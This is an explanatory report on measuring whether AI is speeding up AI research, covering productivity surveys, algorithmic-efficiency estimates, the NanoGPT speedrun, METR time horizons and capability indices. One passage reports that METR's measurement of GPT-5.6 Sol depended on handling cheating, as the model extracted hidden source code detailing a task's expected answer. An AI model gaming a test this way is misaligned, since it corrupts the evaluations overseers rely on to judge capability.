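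METR surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026, including software engineers, researchers, academics and managers. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. Median estimates of the gain in the value of their work were lower, between 1.4 and 2 times across three questions. On one of those questions, respondents put the gain at 1.3 times for March 2025 and 2 times for March 2026, and expected 2.5 times for March 2027. METR's trial was measuring a slowdown in March 2025, though among different people doing different work.

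The sample was not representative, and only about 2 per cent of the people METR emailed replied. METR's own staff, who knew about the trial, reported the smallest gains. METR looked into seven respondents who had given at least two value estimates of tenfold or more. It could inspect public work by two of them and was confident that both had overstated the gain. For surveys inside AI companies, METR recommends asking about value instead of speed, and asking managers or people who study productivity.

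Anthropic's staff have reported larger gains. In one survey, they said they used Claude in 60 per cent of their work and were 50 per cent more productive. The fourfold gain mentioned earlier comes from a later poll of 130 research staff, in March 2026. It was the median answer when they compared their output with Mythos Preview to their output without any AI. The question covered only the kinds of projects they would have worked on anyway, which should exclude some low-value extra work. Anthropic still expects the true figure to be somewhat lower.

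### From code to the pace of progress

None of these figures is a progress multiplier, but researchers have tried to convert them into one. The first step goes from code to researcher uplift. In Kwa's estimate, outlined earlier,

U = M^β

Here U is researcher uplift, M is the growth in code output and β is the share of working time that researchers spent on coding before AI. With M = 8 and β = 0.5, U is 2.83. Kwa chose 0.5 because it was typical of what people he asked found reasonable, but U would be 1.9 if β were 0.3 and 4.3 if β were 0.7.

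The formula also assumes a particular trade-off between code and other research work, but this assumption matters much less. If code is a poor substitute for other work, researchers move their time elsewhere as coding gets easier. An eightfold rise in code output then requires AI to make coding about 23 times as fast, and people spend 17 per cent of their time on it. If code is a good substitute, they spend 83 per cent of their time coding, and a speed-up of about 4.8 times is enough. The uplift is 2.75 in the first case and 2.91 in the second.

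A more serious objection is that the new code may be worth less than the old. AI probably speeds up low-stakes code more than important code, and allowing for this lowers Kwa's estimate to between 2.3 and 2.7. AI may also write more lines for the same job. In METR's 2025 trial, developers wrote somewhere between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines when they could use AI. Dividing by a middle value of 1.83 reduces the eightfold rise to 4.4-fold and the uplift to about 2.

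Nate Rush, a colleague of Kwa's at METR, suspects that both problems are larger. If AI writes 1.5 times as many lines as necessary and about half the code has very little value, the useful increase is closer to 2.5-fold, and the formula gives an uplift of only 1.6. Kwa replies that AI was already writing most of Anthropic's code when output was 2.5 times the old level, so wordiness cannot explain most of the later rise to eightfold. That fairly answers the point about length but doesn't settle how much of the code is useful. If AI also made the rest of a researcher's work 1.3 times as productive, the basic estimate would rise from 2.8 to 3.2. Kwa's own central estimate of the uplift is about 2.5.

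The remaining steps go from researcher uplift to overall progress. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* starts from the staff poll and asks what would follow if employees really did everything four times as fast. With the same labour weight of 0.55 as in the earlier calculation, research speeds up by 4^0.55, or about 2.15 times. Redwood attributes two-thirds of AI progress to better algorithms and one-third to larger training runs, which continue at their old pace. Overall progress is then

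2/3 × 2.15 + 1/3 ≈ 1.75

times as fast. The same steps can be applied to the other estimates.

| Starting point | Researcher uplift | Speed of research | Speed of AI progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eightfold code with Rush's discounts | 1.6 | 1.3 | 1.2 |
| Kwa's central estimate | 2.5 | 1.7 | 1.4 |
| Eightfold code taken at face value | 2.8 | 1.8 | 1.5 |
| Fourfold gain from the staff poll | 4 | 2.15 | 1.75 |

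Redwood Research doubted the fourfold figure. Its own rough guess for uplift at Anthropic was 1.55, close to the first row. It complained that Anthropic had published the poll result without clearly defining productivity. An employee might say "four times" because this week's tasks would have taken four times as long without AI. That is a much weaker claim than doing four times as much valuable work, since the employee would have chosen different tasks without AI.

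The weights are uncertain too, and Redwood considers a labour weight of 0.3 or 0.7 somewhat plausible. With a fourfold uplift, progress would be about 1.3 times as fast at a weight of 0.3 and 2.1 times as fast at 0.7, which is above Anthropic's threshold of a doubling. Redwood estimates that a doubling would take an uplift of about 5.3 with the standard weights and around 8 in the AI Futures Project's model. Anthropic wrote that a doubling would take roughly ten times the uplift it observed, or about 40 if the poll's figure of four is taken literally. Redwood thinks an uplift that large would far more than double the pace of progress.

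These conversions treat AI as extra labour and hold computing power for experiments fixed. If AI also chooses better experiments, as TasteVal suggests it can, the same chips produce more, and the figures in the last two columns of the table are too low. Anthropic's internal data could settle some of the disagreement about the code. METR has since examined such data for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

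## Trend breaks in algorithmic efficiency

Algorithmic efficiency is a more direct signal of the pace of progress than the productivity estimates above, which rely on several uncertain assumptions, such as how much of researchers' time goes to coding and how valuable that code is. It measures what research has produced, excluding gains from extra chips. If AI were making research much more productive, the computation needed to reach a given level of performance should start falling faster than before.

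### Comparing two models

The simplest measurement compares two models from different years that perform equally well. OpenAI trained GPT-2, an early language model, in 2019 for about $43,000. Seven years later nanochat, a small training program by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, produced for $73 a model that matched GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tasks. The cost fell about 600-fold, or 2.5-fold a year. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026), an online essay, uses this pair as a check on estimates of faster progress.

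The essay attributes a roughly sixfold fall in cost to cheaper hardware and the remaining 100-fold fall, or 1.9-fold a year, to software. It splits the software gain into factors of 5 for better learning algorithms, 8 for better training data and 2.5 for fuller use of the chips. Using the chips more fully lowers the cost without reducing the number of calculations, so that number fell only 40-fold, or 1.7-fold a year. The split is a guess, but two separate analyses cited by METR (2026) also estimate the gain since GPT-2 at 1.6- to 1.7-fold a year.

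Estimating the rate of algorithmic progress from a badly chosen pair of models can give absurd results. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026) mentions that GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4 and performed similarly with about a fifth of the training compute. If efficiency rose fivefold every month, it would rise more than 200 million-fold in a year.

### Fitting a curve to many models

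A larger sample reduces this problem. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, started from a scaling law, a formula that predicts a model's loss from its size and its training data:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

The loss L measures how badly the model predicts text, so lower is better. N is the number of parameters, the adjustable values inside the model, and D is the amount of training text. E is the error that would remain however large both became, and the other letters are constants. Ho and colleagues then added the date. They assumed that better algorithms have the same effect as a larger model and more data, and that this effect grows by a constant percentage each year:

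L = E + (A/N^α) · e^(−aY) + (B/D^β) · e^(−bY)

Y is the number of years since a reference date, and a and b set how fast each source of error shrinks. From the fitted values, one can calculate how long progress takes to double a model's effective size (T_N) and its effective data (T_D). Training computation is proportional to size times data, so the two rates add up:

1/T = 1/T_N + 1/T_D

Here T is the time it takes for the required computation to halve. If effective size doubled every 24 months and effective data every 12, T would be 8 months.

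Ho and colleagues estimated from 231 language models dating from 2012 to 2023 that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halved every 8.4 months (95 per cent confidence interval 4.5 to 14.3 months). This is an efficiency gain of about 2.7-fold a year. Their central rates imply a total gain of about 22,000-fold from 2014 to 2023, but no comparison in their data shows a saving that large.

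The formula assumes a constant rate of progress, so it cannot show the rate changing. To look for a speed-up, the researchers let the rate differ before and after a cutoff year. Progress was faster after every cutoff they tried between 2016 and 2020, but the difference was large only for the 2017 cutoff. They warn that the data are too sparse to rule out a modest acceleration.

### Newer estimates

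*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) measured algorithmic efficiency using scores that combine many benchmarks, instead of loss. Its main method gives a sixfold gain a year. Benchmarks capture some of the benefit of post-training, the further training a model receives after learning to predict text. Epoch AI's best guess, which is meant to include all of that benefit, is about tenfold a year.

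*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) measured how much more computation a small transformer, the type of network behind current language models, needed when components were removed. Together, the components reduced the computation needed by less than a factor of ten. The large gains came from switching to transformers from LSTMs, an older type of network, and from a better balance between model size and training data. The benefits of both changes grow with scale. The transformer needed 7.9 times less computation than the LSTM to reach an easy target, but 29 times less to reach a harder one.

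When their effects are extrapolated to the training runs of 2023, these two changes account for 88 per cent of the efficiency gains on a logarithmic scale. Gains since 2012 total 3,360-fold, or about 2.1-fold a year. The extrapolation is long, covering about five orders of magnitude of computation according to Epoch AI.

The newest estimate comes from the Dwarkesh Podcast's *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (September 2026), which trained small models on combinations of public training recipes and public data sets, one of each for every year from 2019 to 2025. Better data gave a 12-fold gain and better recipes 3.7-fold. Together they gave about 15-fold (1.57-fold a year), far less than the 44-fold that multiplying the two gains would suggest. Gundlach and colleagues found a similar overlap, so multiplying the savings that companies announce separately would overstate progress.

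| Estimate | What it compares | Gain per year | Range given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues | Loss of models from 2012 to 2023 | 2.7 | 1.8 to 6.3 |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | Scores on many benchmarks | 6 | 2 to 50 |
| Epoch AI | Best guess for all training | 10 | 2 to 50 |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Separate inventions, extrapolated to 2023 scale | 2.1 | Sensitive to the extrapolation |
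| Dwarkesh Podcast | Small models, 2019 to 2025 | 1.57 | 1.49 to 1.65 |

The ranges are not all the same kind of interval, and the narrow one at the bottom omits much of the uncertainty about whether the chosen recipes and data sets were typical. Even so, the small-scale results agree fairly well, at 1.6 to 1.7, while estimates that include the largest models are mostly higher. Post-training, the private data that companies buy, and gains that grow with scale could each explain part of the gap.

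These ranges make it very hard to spot an explosion from the level of efficiency growth alone. In Anthropic's example of its own threshold, described earlier, efficiency would have to improve 27-fold in a year, which is within Epoch AI's range for ordinary progress. A change in the growth rate is easier to detect, because a method that always overstates progress by the same factor will still show it speeding up. But detecting a change requires researchers to repeat the same measurement, which they have rarely done.

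### Gains that grow with scale

Scale dependence can also create an apparent trend where there is none. In a hypothetical case adapted from *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress*, transformers are 10 times as efficient as LSTMs at the size of 2018 models and 100 times as efficient at the size of 2025 models. Developers switch to transformers in 2018 and then build bigger models without improving their algorithms. A comparison with LSTMs still shows a further tenfold efficiency gain by 2025, or nearly 40 per cent a year.

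Measured gains in algorithmic efficiency depend heavily on the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues describe a series of ever larger transformers whose efficiency improves by 63 per cent a year when compared with LSTMs but not at all when compared with standard transformers. A single human invention can make the measured trend steeper for years. The trend can also steepen without any new idea if companies start buying chips faster, because the measure, which is supposed to exclude hardware, does so only partly.

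The same effect limits what automated research could achieve on a fixed stock of chips. Cunningham and colleagues give an extreme case in which capability equals the quality of the algorithms times the training computation, but any quality above the amount of computation is wasted. With 10 units of computation, raising quality from 5 to 10 doubles capability from 50 to 100, but raising it from 10 to 20 adds nothing until the developer has more computation. However, they suggest that researchers may have found algorithms suited to large scales because budgets were growing. With a fixed budget, research might turn to other kinds of improvement.

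### The NanoGPT speedrun

Public contests avoid some of these problems by fixing the hardware as well as the target. In the NanoGPT speedrun, contestants train a small language model to a set loss on eight H100 chips as quickly as they can. METR counts 77 records by 36 contributors between May 2024 and March 2026, which cut the time from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes. *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months* (2025) gives the times for early and late 2025, and Wang (2026) reports the June 2026 record.

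| Period | Record time | Speed-up | Same pace over a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2024 to January 2025 | 45 min to 3 min | 15 | 58 |
| January to July 2025 | Near 3 min throughout | About 1 | About 1 |
| July to October 2025 | 3 min to 2 min 20 s | 1.3 | 2.7 |
| October 2025 to March 2026 | 2 min 20 s to 1 min 26 s | 1.6 | 3.3 |
| March to June 2026 | 1 min 26 s to 1 min 17 s | 1.1 | 1.5 |

In the second half of 2025, the record began to fall steadily after half a year of almost no progress. People received nearly all the credit for the improvements, though METR's *Q: How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) acknowledges that contestants may have used AI without saying so. By the following June, the pace had dropped again. Someone expecting an intelligence explosion could easily have mistaken this trend break for its start.

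The large gains of 2024 are misleading for a different reason. Most of the first 20 records applied techniques that already existed elsewhere, so the contest was catching up with known research, and any new contest could produce a similarly steep curve. METR attributes a factor of 6.7 in the total 31-fold speed-up to ideas that contestants imported directly, a factor of 3 to ideas they adapted and a factor of only 1.6 to ideas they invented.

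By April 2026, four records credited an AI agent alongside a person. METR judged all four to be shallow or moderate improvements, such as more efficient memory access, though many recent human records were no deeper. One agent found that the code had been ignoring a setting for months without people noticing. The June record, from the company Recursive, also came from AI-driven work and cut the time by 3 per cent. Nobody outside these teams knows how many failed attempts preceded the successes or how closely people guided the agents.

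To get around that, METR (2026) ran agents on the speedrun itself, in the experiment mentioned earlier where gains levelled off after a few thousand dollars. METR defines an agent's "expenditure horizon" as the budget at which people become better value than the agent. The best agents, running GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, had horizons of up to about $3,000. People would achieve little more than a 1 per cent improvement for that money, since each 1 per cent costs them about $2,500. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 also seemed to make progress, but their gains disappeared when METR retested them. Training times vary by chance, so an agent that keeps its best result from many attempts will appear to improve.

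Agents have done better on a separate track where the goal is to minimize training steps. In Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026), Claude Opus 4.7 reached the target in 2,930 steps, against a human record of 2,990. The experiment took about 10,000 runs. The agents mostly combined and tuned methods that people had published, and they failed to improve on the baseline when required to propose new ideas. Prime Intellect's *NanoGPT Speedrun Frontier* compares 18 models on the same track. Fable 5 did best with 2,726 steps, followed by Opus 5 with 2,920, while the older Opus 4.8 needed 3,018. Opus 4.7 needed fewer steps in the first experiment than Opus 4.8 did here, so the two sets of results may not be directly comparable. If agents keep improving as they did from Opus 4.8 to Fable 5, the modest share of records they held in mid-2026 may soon be out of date.

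The speedrun is still a limited guide to frontier research. Its model has only 124 million parameters, so an invention that helps only at large scale would show little benefit there. Some ideas do carry over to large models. Muon, a method for adjusting a model's parameters during training, began in the speedrun, and developers later used it to train Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5.

### Other causes of a steeper trend

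Even a real rise in efficiency may not come from automated research. Ho and colleagues estimate that the transformer alone reduced the required computation about sevenfold, equal to nearly two years of ordinary progress. Their interval runs from 3.3 to 46, so even years later, researchers cannot say precisely how large a jump one invention caused.

Data is harder to separate out. In distillation, a company trains a small model on the output of a larger one. Epoch AI's example is DistilBERT, which kept 97 per cent of the original model's capabilities with 3 per cent of its training computation. The usual accounting leaves out the computation used to train the larger model, so it overstates the gain. Distillation also reduces the computation needed for existing capabilities without necessarily producing new ones. But automated researchers could be well suited to improving data, because they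 can train small models on different selections and see which works best. A jump in data quality could therefore come from automation or from higher spending on data.

Loss doesn't measure most of what post-training adds. Epoch AI estimates the gain from early reasoning models at roughly tenfold on some benchmarks, but companies publish too little about their post-training computation for anyone to work out a reliable trend. This gap matters because participants in METR's pilot survey of 18 forecasters, *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025), considered post-training the part of AI progress most likely to speed up sharply.

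Faster growth in research input also raises the rate of efficiency gains. If r is 1, companies that went from tripling their research input each year to increasing it fivefold would eventually see efficiency grow fivefold each year, even if people did all the research.

Secrecy, by contrast, can hide an acceleration. METR found no clear speed-up in seven public records of optimisation, including the speedrun, but thinks companies may be making undisclosed discoveries. Anthropic has also limited the help that the public version of Fable 5 gives with developing frontier models, so outside contestants may have weaker tools than the company's own staff.

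### What would point to automation

Automation of AI research would be the most likely explanation if efficiency kept rising faster over several generations of models while research staff, experiment budgets and spending on data grew no faster than before. The gain should also appear when researchers hold training computation and the baseline fixed, which would rule out scale as the cause. Many unrelated improvements would be better evidence than one large one, because a single invention can produce a jump but not dozens of separate savings in data, network design and the use of chips.

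The cost of each improvement may be the most useful figure. In the speedrun, a 1 per cent gain has taken about 16 hours of human work, and METR found that the effort behind each record stayed roughly stable. If that cost began to halve repeatedly as agents took over the work, a larger budget could not explain the fall. METR expects that agents will eventually be better value than people at any budget, so that the expenditure horizon no longer exists. If this were true across frontier research, not only in one contest, it would meet many definitions of automated AI R&D. Only the companies have the records of spending, failed experiments and agent use needed to check.

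## Task horizons and capability indices

Outsiders don't have AI companies' internal records, so they mostly judge the pace of progress from finished models. The best-known measure is METR's time horizon, which rates a model by how long the tasks it can complete take humans. Capability indices, such as the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), are the main alternative.

### From task times to a horizon

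A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a person, that the model completes with a given probability, usually 50 per cent. METR's current suite has 228 tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, which take a person anywhere from seconds to more than a day.

METR first pays skilled professionals to attempt the tasks and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. If three people need 30, 60 and 120 minutes, the task counts as 60 minutes long. The model then attempts each task six times, and a program marks each attempt as a success or a failure. Finally, METR fits a logistic curve, which Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, write as

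log(p / (1 − p)) = α − β · log₂(t)

Here p is the model's chance of success and t is the human time. A higher α means a more able model, and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. At p = 50 per cent the left side is zero, so the horizon is 2^(α/β). With t in minutes, α = 4.2 and β = 0.6, the curve gives these values:

| Human time | 8 min | 32 min | 2 h 8 min | 8 h 32 min |
|---|---|---|---|---|
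| Chance of success | 92% | 77% | 50% | 23% |

The horizon is 2 hours 8 minutes, and 26 minutes at 80 per cent reliability. In *tdko's Shortform*, tdo (2025) posted similar first readings for GPT-5: 2 hours 17 minutes, and 25 minutes at 80 per cent reliability.

A two-hour horizon measures the difficulty of tasks by how long they take people, and the model usually finishes much faster. The 50% success rate at that length is an average across tasks. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third of the tasks that take people 90 minutes to three hours, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest. The human times come from people new to the project, who work more slowly than someone who already knows the code.

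### The record so far

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which introduced the method, found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and possibly faster since 2024. When METR (2026) repeated the analysis in January with a larger set of tasks, the doubling time was 131 days (just over four months) for models released since 2023 and 89 days for those released since 2024.

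Part of that apparent speed-up came from the change in tasks. The old suite gave doubling times of 165 and 109 days for the same periods. The new suite lowered the estimated time horizons of two versions of GPT-4 by 35 and 57 per cent and raised GPT-5's by 55 per cent, which made the trend between them steeper.

| Model | Release | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 min | 1.6 to 6.9 min |
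| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 h | 32 min to 1 h 46 min |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2 h | 1 h 14 min to 3 h 21 min |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 h 34 min | 1 h 57 min to 8 h |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5 h 20 min | 2 h 50 min to 12 h 9 min |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | About 12 h | 5.3 to 66 h |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | At least 16 h | 8.5 to 55 h |

The first five readings date from January 2026. METR corrected a statistical mistake in March, so its current figures may differ a little.

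Task horizons have grown faster than even people who follow the measure closely expected. In mid-January, Cotra's median forecast for the end of 2026 was a task horizon of 24 hours, but by early March Cotra considered that much too conservative (*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, 2026). According to Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, recent models including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could in November finish tasks that take a human about a work week, and the horizon was doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

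The trend in time horizons is more reliable than any single horizon estimate. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data to include uncertainty in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every variation, but a plausible systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. An error that makes every task look twice as long doubles every horizon without changing the doubling time, but an error that grows with task length would change it. For example, if METR gave the hardest tasks to its strongest experts, those tasks would look too short, and METR would be understating recent progress. ErnestScribbler could not test for this without more data.

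### When models outgrow the tasks

To locate the 50 per cent point, METR needs tasks that a model fails as well as tasks it completes. If a model completes nearly everything, the curve crosses 50 per cent beyond most of the data, and the position of that crossing depends on a handful of long tasks. In January, only 31 of the 228 tasks were eight hours or longer. METR had timed people on five of those and estimated the lengths of the other 26.

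When METR added Mythos Preview in May, it warned that horizon measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. The uncertainty is large enough to hide a real acceleration or produce a false one. Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview came out two months apart. If their true horizons were 12 and 16 hours, the horizon was doubling about every five months. If they were 12 and 55 hours, it was doubling in less than a month.

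*You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* points out that the intervals for GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet overlap substantially, although Claude 3.5 Sonnet came out 15 months later and is obviously better. The comparison is a little unfair to METR because all models attempt largely the same tasks. An unusual selection of tasks therefore tends to move their estimates together, so the order of two models is more certain than their separate intervals suggest.

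Cheating also complicates these measurements. METR (2026) found in June that its measurement of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol depended heavily on how it detected and treated cheating. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. METR (2026) used five separate tasks, including a low-budget version of the NanoGPT speedrun, to assess Claude Opus 5.5 before its release in September.

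*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presents METR's updated measurements, published in November. The update adds much longer and more open-ended tasks (Newsroom America, *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*, 2026). In one, models had to design new AI evaluations. METR's staff found none of the designs useful, though they rated the newest models "borderline above the bar", compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. Such tasks are closer to research than bug fixing is, but people have to judge the results, so a reliable trend will be hard to establish.

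Horizons on real work may also be far shorter. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) extrapolates an 80 per cent horizon of 26.7 hours for the best models of September 2026, 133 times the figure of about 12 minutes derived from OpenAI's data on its own staff's tasks. Naam adds that the internal figure grew much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations predicted. The gap probably overstates the difference in ability, because an 80 per cent horizon is very sensitive to bad tasks. If a fifth of the jobs that staff assign were impossible, even a perfect model could barely reach 80 per cent. Still, a steep rise on METR's tasks does not show that AI's usefulness in research is rising as steeply.

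### How a capability index works

A capability index does not need human times, so it can draw on many more tests. It uses an item response model, which was first developed for scoring exams. The chance that a model succeeds on an item is

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

Here θ is the model's ability, b is the item's difficulty and a is the item's discrimination, or how sharply it separates weaker models from stronger ones. A model whose ability equals the item's difficulty succeeds half the time. A model whose ability is 10 points above the difficulty succeeds 73 per cent of the time when a = 0.1 and 95 per cent when a = 0.3.

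Researchers estimate abilities, difficulties and discriminations from the results alone, by finding the values that together reproduce those results best. Models need not all take the same tests. If an old model took tests A and B and a new one took B and C, their results on B put both on the same scale. An index can keep working after models have mastered its older tests if someone keeps adding harder ones. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) treats each benchmark as an item, so the formula predicts a model's score on the whole benchmark.

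Epoch AI sets the size of a point by convention, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Those models came out 14 months apart, so one point corresponds to about three weeks of progress at that period's average pace. Zero has no special meaning, so a model that scores 160 is not 7 per cent more capable than one that scores 150.

Capability indices and time horizons are similar measures. Nguyen and Fithian used an item response model to estimate AI models' abilities from METR's data, and after rescaling, their estimates were almost identical to METR's time horizons on a logarithmic scale. A time horizon is in effect an ability score converted into hours, which makes it easier to understand but also dependent on how the time a task takes humans relates to its difficulty for AI.

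A single score also hides differences between skills. GPT-6 Astra leads Claude Fable 5.1 by 166 to 164 on the ECI, but *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* (Lee) reports that it trails by 164 to 167 on software tests alone. High scores do not guarantee good work either. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on Epoch AI's own work. None of them, not even the two with the highest ECI scores, met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee.

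Anthropic calculates its own version of the index, the AECI, which can include models it has not released. AECI and ECI scores are not interchangeable. Todd could not get a clear explanation of how the two indices differ, but guesses that the AECI contains more coding and agentic tasks, in which a model takes many steps on its own, and that progress in mathematics has more influence on the ECI at the top of the scale. That would make the AECI more relevant to automated research, but outsiders cannot check which tasks it contains.

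The AECI gave a striking sign of possible acceleration in 2026. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* estimates by eye from Anthropic's chart that Opus 4.6 scored about 153 and Mythos Preview about 161. That eight-point gain took two months, but would have taken roughly six at the earlier pace. Two models are too few to tell whether this was a one-off jump or a faster trend.

### Why horizons could bend upward anyway

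Task horizons might eventually grow faster than exponentially even if people did all the research, because very long tasks need much the same planning and error correction as somewhat shorter ones.

Suppose a model makes one serious mistake an hour, and any mistake it fails to catch ruins the task. Its task horizon is then proportional to the average time between uncaught mistakes.

| Share of mistakes caught | 80% | 85% | 90% | 95% |
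|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hours between uncaught mistakes | 5 | 6.7 | 10 | 20 |
| Growth from the previous step | | 1.33 | 1.5 | 2 |

Each step improves the skill by the same five points, but the horizon grows by a larger factor than the one before. One more step would make the horizon infinite. Real models will not catch every mistake, but a system that could do any job people can do, however long, would have an infinite horizon, which steady doubling never reaches.

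Nguyen and Fithian found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are nearly equally hard for AI, while difficulty rises fairly steadily with length at other lengths. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold gains. They warn that tasks longer than a day could include another range where difficulty barely rises with length. Models would cross that range quickly, so their time horizons would grow faster for a while even if the pace of research stayed the same.

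A shortening doubling time is weak evidence of a feedback loop. Suppose someone thinks there is a 50 per cent chance of a loop, and expects doubling times to shorten with a probability of 90 per cent if there is one and 60 per cent if there isn't. Seeing them shorten should raise that person's estimate of a loop to only 60 per cent.

An index can help test this argument, which is about how ability converts into task length. If the horizon accelerated while an index stayed on its old trend, the conversion would be the more likely cause. But both sped up in 2024. *METR Time Horizons* suggests that this acceleration came instead from the rapid growth of reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards for success. The essay predicted that doubling times would return to seven months during 2026 or 2027, once this training used a large share of computing budgets. The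 doubling time reported in November 2026 was 3.6 months, which shows no such slowdown yet.

The case for a bend is also unproven. METR found that an exponential curve fitted the horizons up to March 2025 much better than a curve that reaches infinity in finite time. Epoch AI later compared curves but could not determine a growth rate. In a comment on *METR Time Horizons*, a reader noted that Opus 4.6's 80 per cent horizon lay on the existing straight line even though its 50 per cent horizon had jumped. Better planning and error correction should raise both, so the jump may have been partly noise.

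### Public releases and internal models

Most published readings cover models that outsiders can use, while the strongest models at any moment are usually available only inside the companies that built them. METR says its list is not a complete record of the most capable models. It publishes a horizon only once a model is public, and an evaluation usually takes at least one or two weeks. Mythos Preview's reading appeared a month after Anthropic announced the model. At that point METR had no readings for Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 or Grok 4.3.

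METR's autumn assessment of Anthropic gave a rare view of the gap between the company's internal and public models, because its AECI chart included unreleased models. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, notes that two of them share dates with public models and takes them to be different versions of those models. The scores in each pair differ by 1.6 to 1.7 points, or about three weeks of progress at the chart's recent pace. A company's lead over the public is larger when it is using an entirely new model that it has not released in any form, rather than another version of a public one.

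A constant release delay shifts the public curve later without changing its slope, but a changing delay alters the slope too. Suppose a company's internal models gain 2 points a month and it releases them four months later. If it shortens the delay to two months over a four-month period, its public models gain 12 points in that time instead of 8. Progress appears to have sped up by half, though the pace of research inside the company has not changed. If the company instead lengthens the delay, perhaps to test its models or to keep an advantage, the public curve flattens and could hide an internal acceleration.

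## Signs in discoveries, company revenue and the economy

Discoveries, company revenue and economic output are better evidence of whether AI models produce anything new or valuable outside a test, which capability scores don't show.

### Discoveries

The August 2026 METR study *How much has discovery accelerated?* looks for a change of slope in public records of discovery around January 2026, when METR thought AI's effects might become visible. It counts discoveries whether or not anyone credited AI, because many records don't include that information.

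The sharpest change is in software vulnerabilities, which are flaws that attackers could exploit.

| Software | Reported in 2025 | Reported in 2026 | Yearly pace compared with 2025 | Linked to AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cURL | 9 | 36 by 24 June | 8 times | 42% |
| OpenSSL | 6 | 39 by 5 August | 11 times | At least 46% |
| Firefox | 210 | 342 by 4 August | 2.8 times | 11% |
| Microsoft products | 1,243 | 1,927 by 11 August | 2.5 times | 1.3% |

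Some of this rise may come from people searching harder. Anthropic alone offered up to $100 million worth of Mythos Preview use for finding and fixing flaws. Serious flaws have generally increased less than minor ones. The security company VulnCheck counted 45 per cent more reported vulnerabilities in the first half of 2026 than in the previous six months, but the number known to have been exploited rose only 10 per cent, though attacks can come years after a report. Old software also contains a limited number of flaws, so a better search tool could cause a surge that ends once those flaws are found.

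METR thinks progress in mathematics has probably accelerated too, but finds this hard to measure. The mathematician Ben Green keeps a list of 100 open problems, and people solved just under two of them a year from 2019 to 2025. In the eight months after Green revised the list in December 2025, AI helped to settle one problem and half of another, and three mathematicians solved a third problem. At the old rate, there would be about a one in eight chance of three or more solutions in eight months. There are too few of the most famous problems to show a trend. The Riemann hypothesis, which METR still counted as open, was proved with AI in November 2026. The proof is strong evidence of what AI can do in mathematics, but it is only one data point about the pace.

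The seven optimisation records show no clear acceleration. The chess program Stockfish has gained about 50 rating points a year since 2013, and none of that gain is credited to AI. An AI system cut the record time for training a small image classifier by 23 per cent, but that gain was not unusually large for the contest. METR finds the lack of acceleration puzzling. It matters because optimisation is closer to AI research than hunting for security flaws is. But the records are a weak test, because one had not changed since October 2023 and another gets a new entry only once a year. AI agents also collected and analysed the data for the whole study, and METR expects some mistakes remain.

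Publication counts are easier to collect but even harder to interpret. Researchers submitted 377 combinatorics papers to the preprint server arXiv in January 2026 and 743 in July. Monthly submissions across all subjects roughly doubled in two years, reaching 40,363 in September. On 1 October arXiv limited each submitter to two papers a month, explaining in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* that its moderators were seeing more "thin papers of narrow scope". Times Higher Education reported that submissions still rose to 42,152 in October.

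Brand (2026), in *Where is the acceleration of science?*, examined about 70,000 papers and found no rise in the number of theorems, figures or tables per paper. Established authors had their names on more papers, but their output was roughly flat once Brand divided the credit for each paper among its authors. Brand also had AI models check 4,800 proofs, reasoning that the errors AI can catch should have become rarer if mathematicians were using AI to review their work, but these errors became slightly more common in 2025. Brand published this analysis in June, before much of the surge in combinatorics, and had no reliable way to judge how important a result was. A few very important papers would barely affect these averages.

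### Revenue and spending

Revenue is harder to game than a benchmark, because customers have to decide a model is worth paying for. Todd calculated that the combined revenue of the leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing at an annual pace of eightfold in early 2026.

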